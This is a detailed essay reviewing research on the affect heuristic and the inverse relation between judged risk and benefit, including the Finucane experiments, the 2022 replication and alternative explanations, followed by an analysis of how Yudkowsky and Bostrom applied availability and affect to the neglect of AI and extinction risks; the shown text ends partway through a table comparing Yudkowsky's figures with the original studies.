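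The relation disappeared with a different list and stricter instructions. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 survey of 30 activities and technologies with 83 Americans recruited online. They told one group to judge the total benefit to society and ignore the risks, and the other to judge the risk of dying and ignore the benefits. Their published averages for risk and benefit correlate at about +0.06. Smoking and handguns scored high on risk and low on benefit, but firefighting, police work, surgery and nuclear power scored high on both. Either the list or the instructions could explain the difference from the Swedish result.

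### Judging under time pressure

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people who use feelings as a shortcut should rely on them more when they have little time to think, so a time limit should strengthen the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit. In their first experiment, they asked 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, including cars and chemical plants, on a scale from 1 to 7.

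Twenty-six of the students had no time limit. For the other 28, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The researchers chose this limit because it was one standard deviation below the average response time in a pilot test with 10 people. The pressure was mild in practice, since the hurried students took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about 5.5.

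The table shows the correlations between judged risk and judged benefit that Finucane and colleagues found, calculated in three ways.

| How the correlation was calculated | With time limit | Without time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Between the group's average ratings, across 23 items | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| The same, without cigarettes and solar power | −0.69 | −0.62 |
| Between one person's own ratings, across 21 items (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
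| Between different people's ratings of one item (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The last row is the most informative because it shows whether people who give cars higher risk ratings also give them lower benefit ratings. Real differences between items, like those between ecstasy and water, cannot produce this correlation, because everyone is rating the same thing.

All the correlations were stronger under time pressure, but the evidence is weak. The difference between −0.45 and −0.33 barely approached significance, with a *p*-value of 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.11. Across participants, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 with the time limit and 0.07 without it. But the same 54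 students rated every item, so the 23 results are not independent.

The students who took their time showed hardly any inverse relation on this last measure, although Alhakami and Slovic had found stronger correlations for many of the same items. Finucane and colleagues suggested that the Americans in the earlier study had also felt some time pressure, since they rated the items quickly as part of a longer session. They also thought that Australians might see some of these hazards differently. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* also reports weak correlations between people's ratings in a survey about unlawful file sharing, −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books.

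### People who think harder

If haste strengthens the inverse relation, people who are inclined to stop and think should show a weaker one. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 students a range of mental tests and correlated each student's ratings of risk and benefit across the 64 activities. These correlations averaged −0.54. They were weaker among students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, and among those who scored higher on tests of intelligence, arithmetic and understanding of statistics.

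After accounting for general intelligence, only cognitive reflection still predicted a weaker inverse relation, with a correlation of 0.32 and a *p*-value of 0.043. This result is uncertain, because the other correlations in the paper imply a value nearer 0.29, which would not be statistically significant with 41 people. Skagerlund and colleagues also urged caution because of the small sample.

Sleboda and Lagerkvist found the opposite in a survey of 3,228 Swedes. Participants rated the harms and benefits of five technologies, including pesticides and vaccines, and reported how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among the 635 who enjoyed it most, judged harm and benefit to humans were negatively correlated, from −0.39 to −0.60. Among the 500 who enjoyed it least, the correlations were positive, from 0.34 to 0.44. Sleboda and Lagerkvist suggest that people who enjoy effortful thinking may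 use it to defend opinions they already hold.

A simpler explanation is that some participants agreed with almost everything. Eighteen of the questionnaire's 30 statements express a dislike of thinking, so someone who agreed with all 30 would score 84, low enough to fall into the second group. The same habit could lead people to give high ratings to both harm and benefit, and enough such people would make the correlation positive. The second group's average ratings look rather indiscriminate, since they were all between 6.4 and 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 11, for every technology and for both harm and benefit.

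The two Swedish studies also measured different things. Skagerlund and colleagues looked at each person's ratings of many activities, while Sleboda and Lagerkvist compared different people's ratings of one technology at a time. It is therefore unclear whether more careful thought weakens the inverse relation.

### Messages about only risk or only benefit

Finucane and colleagues' second experiment provides better evidence, because they tried to change one judgment directly and then checked whether the other changed. Students at the University of Oregon read short messages about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student was told that all three technologies had high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The paper gives the sample as 213, but the four groups add up to 219, the number the researchers used in their results.

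The high-risk message about nuclear power described radioactive waste and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The low-risk message described the industry's safety record and federal regulation. The high-benefit message said that nuclear power does not depend on imported oil. The low-benefit message said that nuclear power produced only a small percentage of the country's electricity and that other sources could replace it.

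The students rated the risk and benefit of each technology on ten-point scales before and after reading. A message about risk should have had little effect on judged benefit if the students judged the two separately. But if they judged both from a general feeling, a message that made them like the technology more should have raised judged benefit and lowered judged risk, whichever of the two it mentioned.

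For example, the low-risk message about nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it contained no information about benefits.

The table compares the original results with those of a much larger replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022), for the judgments that the messages did not mention. The last column gives the average change, in points on the ten-point scale.

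| Message | Judgment not mentioned | Predicted change | Technologies that changed as predicted, 2000 | Average change, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | 3 of 3 | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | 3 of 3 | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | 3 of 3 | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | 1 of 3 | −0.14 |

In the original experiment, the prediction failed only for low-benefit messages about nuclear power and food preservatives. Individual students were much less consistent than this overall pattern. Across the 657 times a student read a message, the judgment that the message addressed moved in the intended direction in 50 percent of cases, stayed the same in 33 percent, and moved the wrong way in 16 percent.

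Finucane and colleagues focused mainly on the 331 cases in which the message had changed the judgment it targeted. The other judgment moved as predicted in 45 percent of these cases and in the opposite direction in 23 percent. Selecting only successful cases weakens the benefit of random assignment, since people whom a message persuades may differ from those it doesn't. Across all 657 cases the margin was smaller, with 34 percent moving as predicted and 22 percent in the opposite direction.

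The best-known figure from the experiment is a correlation of −0.75, which Efendić and colleagues give as −0.74. To calculate it, Finucane and colleagues divided each average change by its standard error. For each of the 12 combinations of message and technology, this gave one *t*-value for the judgment mentioned in the message and another for the unmentioned one. They then correlated the 12 pairs of *t*-values.

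This correlation measures how consistently the two judgments moved in opposite directions, not how far they moved. Suppose every message had moved the unmentioned judgment exactly a tenth as far as the mentioned one, in the opposite direction. If all the standard errors were equal, the correlation would be −1 despite the small effect on the unmentioned judgment.

### The 2022 replication

Efendić and colleagues repeated the message experiment with the original materials in two preregistered studies, one of Americans and one of Britons. Each study had 776 people after exclusions. The same calculation as in 2000 gave correlations of −0.87 for the Americans and −0.84 for the Britons.

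They also used a stricter analysis. Finucane and colleagues had mostly counted how often ratings rose or fell, which treats a one-point change the same as a five-point change. The new analysis used the size of each change, adjusted for people's initial ratings, and accounted for each person having rated three technologies. They still found the inverse relation. Slovic, Finucane and Alhakami (2009) had deposited the original answers in a data archive as *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making*, so researchers could analyse those the same way.

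The stricter analysis allows an estimate of how much changing one judgment changes the other. People who read high-risk messages raised their risk ratings by about 2.8 points relative to those who read low-risk messages. The two groups' benefit ratings differed by about 1.75 points, or roughly 60 percent as much, although neither message mentioned benefit. High-benefit and low-benefit messages moved benefit ratings about 2.3 points apart but risk ratings only about half a point apart, or 20 percent as much.

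Judged risk was thus somewhat easier to change than judged benefit, and messages about risk changed judged benefit much more than messages about benefit changed judged risk. Most of this difference in spillover came from the low-benefit messages. People who read them lowered their ratings of benefit considerably, so they had evidently absorbed the information. But their ratings of risk fell very slightly, whereas the affect heuristic predicts a rise. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, since the same messages had mostly failed in 2000.

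Efendić and colleagues suggested that people may feel little when they learn that something is not very useful, or may pay more attention to risks. People might also recognise that society seldom tolerates things that are both useless and dangerous. The wording may have contributed for nuclear power. A reader told that it supplied only a small percentage of electricity could reasonably infer that there were few plants, and so less total danger to the country.

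The researchers also had the American participants use sliders to report how pleasant and how energetic they felt. The inverse relation was slightly stronger among those in a more pleasant mood, which conflicts with an earlier experiment, cited by Efendić and colleagues, in which a bad mood made the relation stronger. The new result is fragile because it was one of three mood effects in the same analysis, its *p*-value was 0.025, and very few participants reported feeling bad. The affect heuristic is also about people's feelings toward a particular thing, such as nuclear power, rather than their general mood.

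Efendić and colleagues did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, so the evidence that time pressure strengthens the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit remains much weaker than the evidence from the message experiments.

### Whether feelings carry the effect

The message experiments show that changing people's beliefs about a technology's risk changes how beneficial they think it is, and that raising its judged benefit lowers its judged risk. Neither Finucane and colleagues nor Efendić and colleagues asked people how they felt about the technologies, so they could not show that feelings connect the two judgments. This makes the low-benefit messages particularly hard to interpret. Judged risk did not rise after those messages, but that counts against the affect heuristic only if the messages made people like the technologies less. If people's feelings did not change,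 the affect heuristic predicts no change in judged risk.

Efendić and colleagues found in a statistical test that the change in the judgment mentioned in the message could account for the change in the other. We would expect this result if people reasoned directly from risk to benefit, without consulting their feelings, but also if a single feeling changed both ratings. The order of the ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because people gave both ratings after reading the message.

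People may also take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, and so answer nearly the same question twice. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports an inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit in both experts' and the public's judgments of artificial intelligence, and suggests that people want their opinions to be consistent.

The experiments also measured ratings of risk, not estimates of how many people die. Someone who raises their risk rating for nuclear power from 6 to 8 after reading about Chernobyl may expect more deaths, or may only mean that it now seems worse. Such a change cannot explain why people overestimate deaths from tornadoes unless their estimates of deaths change too.

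A more direct test would change people's feelings without giving any information about risk or benefit. Efendić and colleagues cite an experiment by Carmen Keller and others in which people who saw photographs of flooded houses judged the risk higher. Such photographs can upset people, but they also provide vivid examples of floods, so availability could explain the result just as well.

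## Other explanations of the inverse relation between risk and benefit

Several processes other than feelings could link judgments of risk and benefit. Some would explain why ratings of risk and benefit correlate in surveys, but not why a message about risk changes how people judge benefit.

### Settled attitudes

A halo effect is a tendency to judge each of a thing's qualities by one's overall opinion of it. Someone who has opposed nuclear power for twenty years may rate it as dangerous and useless without feeling anything while answering. Finucane and colleagues compared their results to a halo effect. They used "affect" to mean both a feeling that people experience and a quality of goodness or badness attached to a thing. A settled dislike counts as affect in the second sense, so the halo effect is an alternative only to the narrower claim that people consult a feeling when they answer.

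The inverse relation should change with people's state of mind if it comes from momentary feelings, but stay fairly constant if it comes from settled attitudes. Skagerlund and colleagues cite a study in which people's judgments of risk and benefit were moderately stable over two years. That stability fits settled attitudes, although a hazard could also arouse the same feeling each time. Putting people under time pressure does not distinguish the two explanations either, because hurried people may fall back on old opinions as readily as on feelings. Finucane and colleagues cite an experiment by Dijker and Koomen in which people in a hurry seemed to rely more on their attitudes toward social groups.

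The correlation in the Swedish survey did not depend on the same people rating both risk and benefit, so any attitude that caused it must have existed before the questions were asked.

### Inferences from the messages

Each message covered only risk or only benefit, so Finucane and colleagues argued that people who reasoned from the evidence would not change their judgment of the other. The messages about nuclear power make this doubtful. The low-risk message said that every plant has federal regulators on site, and a reader might suppose that the government would not go to such trouble for a useless industry. The high-risk message said that the waste needs guarding for thousands of years and could be turned into weapons. Students asked to rate the benefit to society might have subtracted these drawbacks. The high-benefit message said that nuclear power already supplied a substantial share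 of American electricity, so a reader might infer that it could not be very dangerous.

Readers may also draw conclusions from what a message leaves out. If it lists only advantages, they may assume the writer thinks the drawbacks are minor. The researchers partly guarded against this by telling students that each technology also had risks (or benefits) that the message would not discuss.

If people infer benefit from what a message says about risk, their benefit ratings should follow the message, but if they rely on an overall opinion or feeling, the ratings should follow their own change of mind. Individual answers in the 2000 study fit the second prediction slightly better. When a message changed the judgment it addressed in the intended direction, the other judgment moved as predicted about twice as often as it moved the opposite way. When the addressed judgment stayed the same, the other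 moved as predicted in only 20 percent of cases and the opposite way in 15 percent. In the 108 cases where the addressed judgment moved against the message, the other judgment fit the reader's own change of mind in 33 percent and the message in 26 percent.

This is weak evidence against inference, because people who ignored or disbelieved a message would not have drawn conclusions from it either. The difference in the 108 cases is about eight answers and could easily be due to chance.

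Inference explains the results for low-benefit messages better than the affect heuristic does. The low-benefit message about natural gas, which Efendić and colleagues reused in their replication, said that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting, refrigeration or running machinery. That is a reason to think gas less useful but no reason to think it more dangerous, and low-benefit messages hardly changed judged risk in the replication. Researchers could test the inference account more directly by telling readers that a coin toss had decided which facts they would see. If readers had been inferring the writer's opinion from the choice of facts, a message about only risk or only benefit should then have less effect on how they judge the other.

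### Trust in regulators and companies

People who trust the nuclear industry and its regulators may believe both that the plants are safe and that the promised benefits are real, while people who distrust them may doubt both. Trust would then produce an inverse relation across people even if nobody reasoned from risk to benefit or relied on their feelings about nuclear power.

Trust would have to be closely tied to both judged risk and judged benefit to explain much of the relation. If trust is the only link between them, their correlation equals the product of their correlations with trust. Correlations of −0.5 with risk and 0.5 with benefit would give only −0.25. Finucane and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.37 across students judging under time pressure, which would require trust to have a correlation of about 0.6 in size with each judgment.

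If trust were the main cause, the relation should also be stronger for technologies that companies and authorities control than for activities that people control themselves. The 23 items in the time-pressure experiment allow a rough check. Industries or authorities mostly control ten of them (water fluoridation, chemical plants, food preservatives, pesticides, natural gas, chemical fertilizers, food irradiation, nuclear power, railroads and air travel), and the correlations for these average −0.42 with the time limit and −0.06 without it. People mostly control nine others themselves (alcoholic drinks, beef, cars, cigarettes, roller blades, surfing, swimming pools, motorcycles and bicycles), and the correlations for these average −0.36 with the limit and −0.15 without it.

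Neither group has a consistently stronger relation. The sorting is debatable and each correlation comes from fewer than 30 students, so trust may still matter for some technologies. But the strongest correlation on the list was for alcoholic drinks, where trust in a regulator seems unlikely to matter much.

Trust may have contributed to the results of the message experiments, since the low-risk message about nuclear power praised federal oversight. An explanation based on trust also correctly predicts that low-benefit messages will not change judged risk, because they give no reason to distrust anyone. However, high-benefit messages lowered judged risk in both the original experiment and the replication, even though the one about nuclear power did not mention safety or regulation.

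### Benefit after subtracting harm

People may also subtract harm when they are asked to rate benefit. The researchers asked how beneficial each technology was "in general", so someone who thinks cars are extremely useful but also kill many people could reasonably give them a middling rating. Finucane and colleagues recognised that this could explain the earlier survey results.

Such subtraction can produce a strong inverse relation between ratings even if people's underlying beliefs about risk and benefit are unrelated. Let *R* be how risky a person thinks something is and *B* how useful they think it is before subtracting any harm. Suppose *R* and *B* are uncorrelated and vary equally. If people report *R* as the risk but *B* − ½*R* as the benefit, the two ratings correlate at

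−½ ÷ √(1 + ¼) = −0.45.

If people also subtract half the benefit when rating risk, reporting *R* − ½*B*, the correlation becomes −0.80. It would still be −0.66 if their underlying beliefs about risk and benefit correlated at +0.3.

Finucane and colleagues replied that weighing harm against benefit takes thought, so time pressure should weaken the inverse relation. In their experiment, students under time pressure instead showed a stronger relation than students without a time limit. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that people deliberately subtract harm from benefit, although the effect of time pressure was itself uncertain. The objection is weaker if most people take "beneficial" to mean "good on balance", because they would then need no calculation.

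The survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber fits the subtraction account, since the inverse relation disappeared when the instructions forbade subtraction. But the survey also used a different list of activities, and the instructions may have led people to set their feelings aside as well. Skagerlund and colleagues used separate groups, but this does not prevent subtraction, because someone who rates only benefits can still take harms into account.

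Subtraction is also a simple explanation for why messages about risk changed ratings of benefit more than messages about benefit changed ratings of risk. People may subtract harm when they rate benefit but seldom subtract benefit when they rate risk. For example, people would ordinarily call a medicine less beneficial if it had terrible side effects, but they wouldn't say it had fewer side effects because it was useful. The affect heuristic can explain the same results only with an extra assumption.

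However, subtracting harm from benefit gives people no reason to lower their risk ratings, as they did after reading high-benefit messages. Some other process must explain that change, whether it is inference, an attitude or a feeling.

### Which hazards and which correlation

The inverse relation in surveys depends partly on which activities researchers ask about. In the study of 41 Swedish students, average judged risk and benefit correlated at −0.77 across 64 activities. Across eight of those activities (buying stocks, having children, driving, changing careers, golf, chess, scratch tickets and video games), the same students' ratings correlated at about +0.58. These eight were deliberately chosen to give a positive correlation, but they show that a list of ordinary activities can reverse the sign without any change in how people judge.

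The same issue affects the argument that risk and benefit must be positively related because society bans things that are dangerous and useless. Suppose activities are split equally among the four combinations of high or low risk with high or low benefit, so that risk and benefit are uncorrelated. Banning everything with high risk and low benefit makes the correlation +0.5 among the activities that remain. A researcher who includes ecstasy and shoplifting in the list, as Skagerlund and colleagues did, brings back the type that the ban removed. A researcher who also leaves out activities with high risk and high benefit, such as surgery and firefighting, gets a correlation of −0.5.

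Averaging people's ratings before correlating them creates a further problem. The affect heuristic describes how an individual judges, but a correlation between averages can be negative even if no individual judges that way. The following table gives invented ratings by three people, each of whom regularly uses a different vehicle. The first number in each pair is judged risk and the second is judged benefit, on a scale from 1 to 7.

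| Rater | Motorcycles | Cars | Bicycles | Correlation between risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, a motorcyclist | 7, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | +0.76 |
| Ben, a driver | 4, 2 | 6, 6 | 2, 4 | +0.50 |
| Clara, a cyclist | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 7 | +0.76 |
| Average of the three | 5, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 5 | −1.00 |

Each of the three people rates their own vehicle as both riskier and more beneficial than the other two do, perhaps because they know more about it. Their ratings of risk and benefit therefore rise together, and for any single vehicle, the correlation between the two ratings across the three people would be +1. Averaging cancels these personal patterns and leaves only their shared tendency to see motorcycles as riskier and less useful than bicycles.

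Real data are less extreme. Among the Swedes who rated both risk and benefit in the online survey, the correlation between average risk and average benefit ratings was −0.85, while correlations within individuals averaged −0.50. Averaging therefore made the relation look stronger but did not create it. The correlations within individuals can still reflect real differences between activities.

Neither the choice of hazards nor averaging can explain the results of the message experiments, because the same people rated the same three technologies before and after reading the messages.

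### Learning that high rewards are risky

People have many opportunities to learn that large rewards are hard to get. Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, looked for this pattern in six settings, including horse races and life insurance. They call the relation negative because the chance of a payoff falls as the payoff grows. A lower chance of success means more risk, so this pattern corresponds to a positive relation between risk and benefit, the opposite of what people report for technologies.

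In American roulette, a $1 bet on red wins $1 with a chance of 18 in 38, and a $1 bet on a single number wins $35 with a chance of 1 in 38. Competition between buyers and sellers can push many other gambles toward a similar trade-off. If a bet costs *l* when it fails and gains *g* when it succeeds, it is fair when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

*p* × *g* = (1 − *p*) × *l*, so *p* = *l* ÷ (*l* + *g*).

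The probability of winning, *p*, must therefore fall as *g* rises. Filtering out bad options has a similar effect. Dairy farmers who buy bull semen want a high chance of conception and profitable daughters. These two qualities correlated at −0.39 among 136 bulls in one company's catalogue, but at only −0.13 among 1,905 bulls from which companies select. Companies drop bulls that are poor on both counts, much as society bans activities that are both dangerous and useless.

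Pleskac and Hertwig proposed that people use a risk–reward heuristic, inferring the unknown chance of a payoff from its size. To test this, they let 138 students earn $2 and then offered them a gamble that cost $2 to play. They told each student the prize, which was $2.50, $4, $10 or $20, but not how many of the 100 marbles in a basket would win it. In a fair gamble, 80 marbles would win the smallest prize and 10 the largest. Students offered larger prizes expected fewer winning marbles, although their estimates fell less steeply than the numbers for a fair gamble. In a second experiment, with imaginary gambles, the pattern was similar but weaker.

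Leuker, Pachur and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting risk–reward structures in decision making under uncertainty*, tested whether people adjust this expectation to their experience. Across three experiments, 352 participants evaluated gambles in which larger payoffs were less likely, more likely, or neither. Many learned the pattern without being told about it and used it to estimate the chances of winning new payoffs.

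People found it harder to learn that large payoffs were more likely. In the third experiment, participants estimated the chance that the temperature in Berlin on a given day had been within a certain range. Those who had learned that large payoffs were unlikely gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower when a bet on that range paid 2,000 units of play money than when it paid 100, although the payoff could not have affected the weather. Those who had seen the opposite pattern showed no reliable difference. When asked about payoffs alone, they answered near 50 percent whatever the amount. Leuker and colleagues suggest that these participants had already expected large payoffs to be unlikely before the experiment.

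Leuker and colleagues argue that these results count against the affect heuristic, because people who like large payoffs should judge them less risky and therefore more likely. This is a fair objection to the idea that people always judge from a general feeling, but the chance of missing a prize is different from the danger of an activity. Someone can believe that bigger jackpots are harder to win and also think that gambling as a whole is dangerous and does little good. The Swedish students rated casino gambling an average of 4.5 for risk and 2.2 for benefit on a seven-point scale.

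People therefore seem to expect risk and reward to rise together when they compare prizes from similar gambles, but often expect the reverse when they compare whole activities. Experience may explain some of the difference, because people can see many lotteries with different prizes and odds but have little chance to observe whether more useful chemical plants cause more deaths. The difference is not clear-cut, since a study by Ganzach, cited by Efendić and colleagues, found an inverse relation in judgments about finance too. Pleskac and Hertwig also limit their heuristic to settings where larger payoffs are less likely, and warn that it would mislead people where laws and social norms make valuable behaviour common.

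Defenders of the affect heuristic can accept, as Efendić and colleagues do, that people may learn such patterns and still judge mostly by feeling. But this combined account is harder to refute. After a low-benefit message, for example, feelings could explain a rise in judged risk, learned knowledge could explain a fall, and a balance between the two could explain no change.

### Changing feelings without giving information

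Finucane and colleagues acknowledged that neither of their experiments ruled out reasoning, but considered a common feeling the simplest explanation of both. One way to test this is to change people's moods. A bad mood with an unrelated cause gives people no information about a technology's regulators, uses or dangers, so if it strengthened the inverse relation, neither trust nor inference from a message would explain the change. Västfjäll and others found this effect in an earlier experiment, but the mood result from the replication conflicts with theirs. The replication is weaker evidence because it measured people's existing moods instead of changing them, but the disagreement leaves the effect of mood uncertain.

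Other studies of feelings rule out fewer alternatives. The photographs of flooded houses in Keller's experiment contained no information about benefits or regulators, but the reported effect was on perceived risk, so it does not explain why risk and benefit move in opposite directions. Efendić and colleagues also cite work by Siegrist and Sütterlin, in which people judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power because they felt more negatively about it. Those feelings came with years of opinions and information, which could have influenced the judgments directly. Skagerlund and colleagues mention a study that linked risk perception to affect using an implicit association test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures. The test does not rely entirely on people's own ratings, but a quick association between "nuclear" and "bad" could reflect a settled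 attitude as easily as a feeling.

A cleaner experiment would pair invented technologies with pleasant or unpleasant pictures, much as Ingendahl and colleagues paired invented brand logos with words, and then ask participants to judge each technology's risk and benefit. Participants would have no message to reason from, no regulator to trust and no known harms to subtract from the benefits. If the pleasant pictures lowered judged risk and raised judged benefit, the main remaining alternative to the affect heuristic would be the halo effect, because the pictures might create a lasting attitude as well as a feeling.

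## How writers on AI risk used availability and affect

In 2006 the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted a survey of psychological errors, including availability and the affect heuristic, for a book on global catastrophes. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) covers ten topics, including hindsight and overconfidence, and is mainly for people who estimate the chances of disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. Availability takes up about one of the chapter's 29 pages.

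### From letters to extinction

Yudkowsky begins with the claim that most people think the letter R is more common at the start of words than in third place. He then says that the same heuristic, availability, distorts estimates of risk, and cites two kinds of error from the 1978 study, primary bias and mistakes in particular comparisons, such as whether homicide or diabetes kills more people. He also cites correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 between people's errors and newspaper coverage, but these correlations depend heavily on a single category of death.

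Yudkowsky uses floods to extend the argument from misjudged deaths to disasters people have never seen. He writes that people refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices, and quotes Robert Kates's remark that residents of flood plains are "prisoners of their experience". He also cites research on dams, which make floods rarer but seem to make people careless, so average yearly damage rises.

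From this Yudkowsky concludes that the small hazards people have lived through set an upper limit on the risks they take seriously. A society that has stopped its regular small floods will build on the flood plain, while one that still has them will guard only against small floods. Almost every society fits one of these two cases, so on this account hardly any history of small disasters would lead people to prepare for large ones. In the 2006 draft he wrote that "people" do not extrapolate from small hazards to large ones, but he changed this to "most people" in the published version.

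Yudkowsky concludes in a single sentence that risks of human extinction "may tend to be underestimated", since humanity has never yet encountered an extinction event. A footnote in the published chapter credits Milan Ćirković, one of the book's editors, with pointing out a possible near-exception, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 75,000 years ago, which may have left only a few thousand survivors. Yudkowsky notes that it happened before the invention of writing and so is not in historical memory. Availability depends on what people can recall, so a forgotten disaster does not raise their estimate of the risk.

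The studies of letters and deaths support this conclusion less than their place in the argument suggests. They concern words and dangers that people have met or heard of, and the finding that people overestimate rare causes of death is, if anything, a reason to expect them to exaggerate the chance of extinction. Only the flood research suggests that people would neglect the risk. The rest of the case is a deduction from the definition of availability, which implies that an event with no examples to recall should seem unlikely.

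### Feelings about new technologies

Yudkowsky introduces the affect heuristic with an experiment on airport safety. People rated their support for buying new equipment from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives, but 13.6 when it would save 98 percent of 150 lives, even though that is fewer. The researchers' explanation was that people can easily see that 98 percent is close to the best possible result, but find it hard to judge how good it is to save 150 lives.

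He then describes the experiments by Finucane and colleagues on perceived risk and benefit, and a study by Yoav Ganzach of how analysts judged shares. When the shares were unfamiliar, the analysts expected the ones they thought good to have both low risk and high returns. When the shares were familiar, they expected riskier ones to earn more. Economic theory predicts the second pattern, because investors pay extra for safe shares and so earn less on them. People usually know little about future technologies, so Yudkowsky thought they would judge them much as the analysts judged unfamiliar shares.

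He uses himself as an example. When he first thought about these technologies, he expected the most benefit from AI and felt no anxiety about it. He expected more benefit from nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) than from biotechnology, and worried less about misuse of nanotechnology than about an engineered virus. After working through the problems in more detail, he still ranked the benefits in about the same order, but his worries had reversed, and the most beneficial technologies now seemed the most dangerous.

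This is the closest Yudkowsky comes in the chapter to explaining why someone might neglect AI risk in particular. It applies to people with high hopes for AI. The same heuristic should make people who dislike AI exaggerate its dangers, so it can explain neglect by the public as a whole only if most people feel good about the technology. One person's recollection is also weak evidence, as he could have changed his mind for reasons that had little to do with affect.

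Yudkowsky also uses affect to explain scope neglect, the failure to care much more when much more is at stake. In one study, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk of death from chlorinated water raised the amount people would pay only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. He writes that the most widely accepted explanation is that people respond to a mental picture, such as one exhausted bird soaked in oil, which stays the same however many birds there are.

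If this is right, people could judge the probability of extinction correctly and still do too little about it, because seven billion deaths would not feel much worse than seven million. Scope neglect is therefore a separate explanation from availability, and the criticisms of the death-rate studies do not apply to it.

### Whether Yudkowsky blamed availability for the neglect of AI

The section on availability in Yudkowsky's chapter never mentions AI, and it draws only a hedged conclusion about extinction in general. Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky answers people who ask why, if some existential risk is real, so few others are doing anything about it. He lists ten possible reasons, each introduced with "may". For example, people may not recall any past extinction events, or they may take good news about a technology's benefits as good news about its risks. Other possible reasons include overconfidence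 and the unpleasantness of the subject.

Yudkowsky gives more space to bystander apathy, the tendency of people in groups to leave an emergency to others. In one experiment, 75 percent of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming under the door, but only 10 percent did so when two actors beside them ignored it. He suggests that people who wonder why nobody else is worried about extinction may be doing what those subjects did, looking around for a reaction and seeing none.

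When he does connect availability with AI, the problem he describes is a vivid example rather than the lack of one. He complains that journalists writing about AI cite the *Terminator* films, in which machines wage war on humanity, almost as if they were documentaries. He thinks people recall the films as though they were historical cases, even though nobody believes they are true. He calls this mixture of anchoring and availability "generalization from fictional evidence". It could make people worry more about AI, but about the wrong thing, such as armies of robots.

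Yudkowsky also acknowledged that there was not yet any experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks, and said there should be. He was therefore applying general findings to a new subject. Many of his examples of error concern experts and forecasters, including himself. He had once stated that AI had a 90 percent chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025, but had since come to regard this as "complete gibberish" because he could not say where the numbers came from.

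### The 2007 post

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in *Availability* (2007), a short post for a general audience. He wrote that events that have never happened "are not recalled, and hence deemed to have probability zero", and called this an absurdity bias. The post uses the same flood research as the chapter but mentions neither AI nor extinction.

It also gives more attention to the media. Yudkowsky argues that in the distant past people saw most things for themselves or heard about them from a witness. A report on the internet may have passed through six bloggers, each of whom chose what to repeat, so availability should now cause larger errors. He concedes that the newspaper study cannot separate the effects of coverage and vividness, but concludes that "either way, an availability bias is at work". That does not follow, because people might remember murders well and still estimate their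 frequency in some other way.

One result in the 1978 study fits poorly with the claim about probability zero. None of the students whom Lichtenstein and colleagues asked about their experience knew anyone who had died of vitamin poisoning, and they had hardly ever heard of such a death in the media (an average of 1.23 on a scale from 1, never, to 5, often). Yet the two groups that estimated death tolls gave typical answers of 237 and 44 a year, when the true figure was about one. Having almost no examples to recall did not lead people to answer zero, though they may have assumed that every cause on the list killed somebody.

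### Bostrom's explanations of neglect

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who edited the book with Ćirković, had already complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about threats to humanity's survival. He suggested that people neglect these threats because many of the gravest come from technologies we have only recently begun to understand, because the subject is speculative and crosses many disciplines, and because people dislike thinking about depressing things. He added that work against these risks offers less of a "feel-good dividend" than other good causes, because the goal is abstract and there are no current victims.

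None of these reasons requires people to misjudge probabilities by relying on memory. Bostrom's proposed "good-story bias" is closer to availability. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overestimate disasters that make good stories, such as an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes defeat, and underestimate dull ones, such as everyone suddenly dying without warning. Yudkowsky cites this idea alongside his own remarks on *Terminator*.

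Bostrom was much more cautious than Yudkowsky about the psychological evidence. He called the study of risk perception "active but rather messy" and its data on bias ambiguous. He reported the common belief that the public overestimates well-publicised dangers such as murders and plane crashes, but cited a 2001 paper by Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena as evidence against it. He summarised the data as consistent with people estimating risks rationally, apart from a slight distortion because exact figures take effort to remember. He also wondered whether people had become more accurate since the early studies because they had heard about the results. He warned that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would have to be applied carefully to existential risks.

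### Checking the citations

The table compares some of Yudkowsky's statements with the results of Lichtenstein and colleagues and of Finucane and colleagues.

| Statement | Where | Original result |
|---|---|---|
| Disease kills about 16 times as many people as accidents | Chapter and post | 15.4 times as many |
| People thought accidents killed about as many as disease | Chapter and post | Students put disease deaths at 1.62 times accident deaths, League members at 11.6 times |
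| Suicide is twice as frequent as homicide | Post | 1.3 times as frequent |
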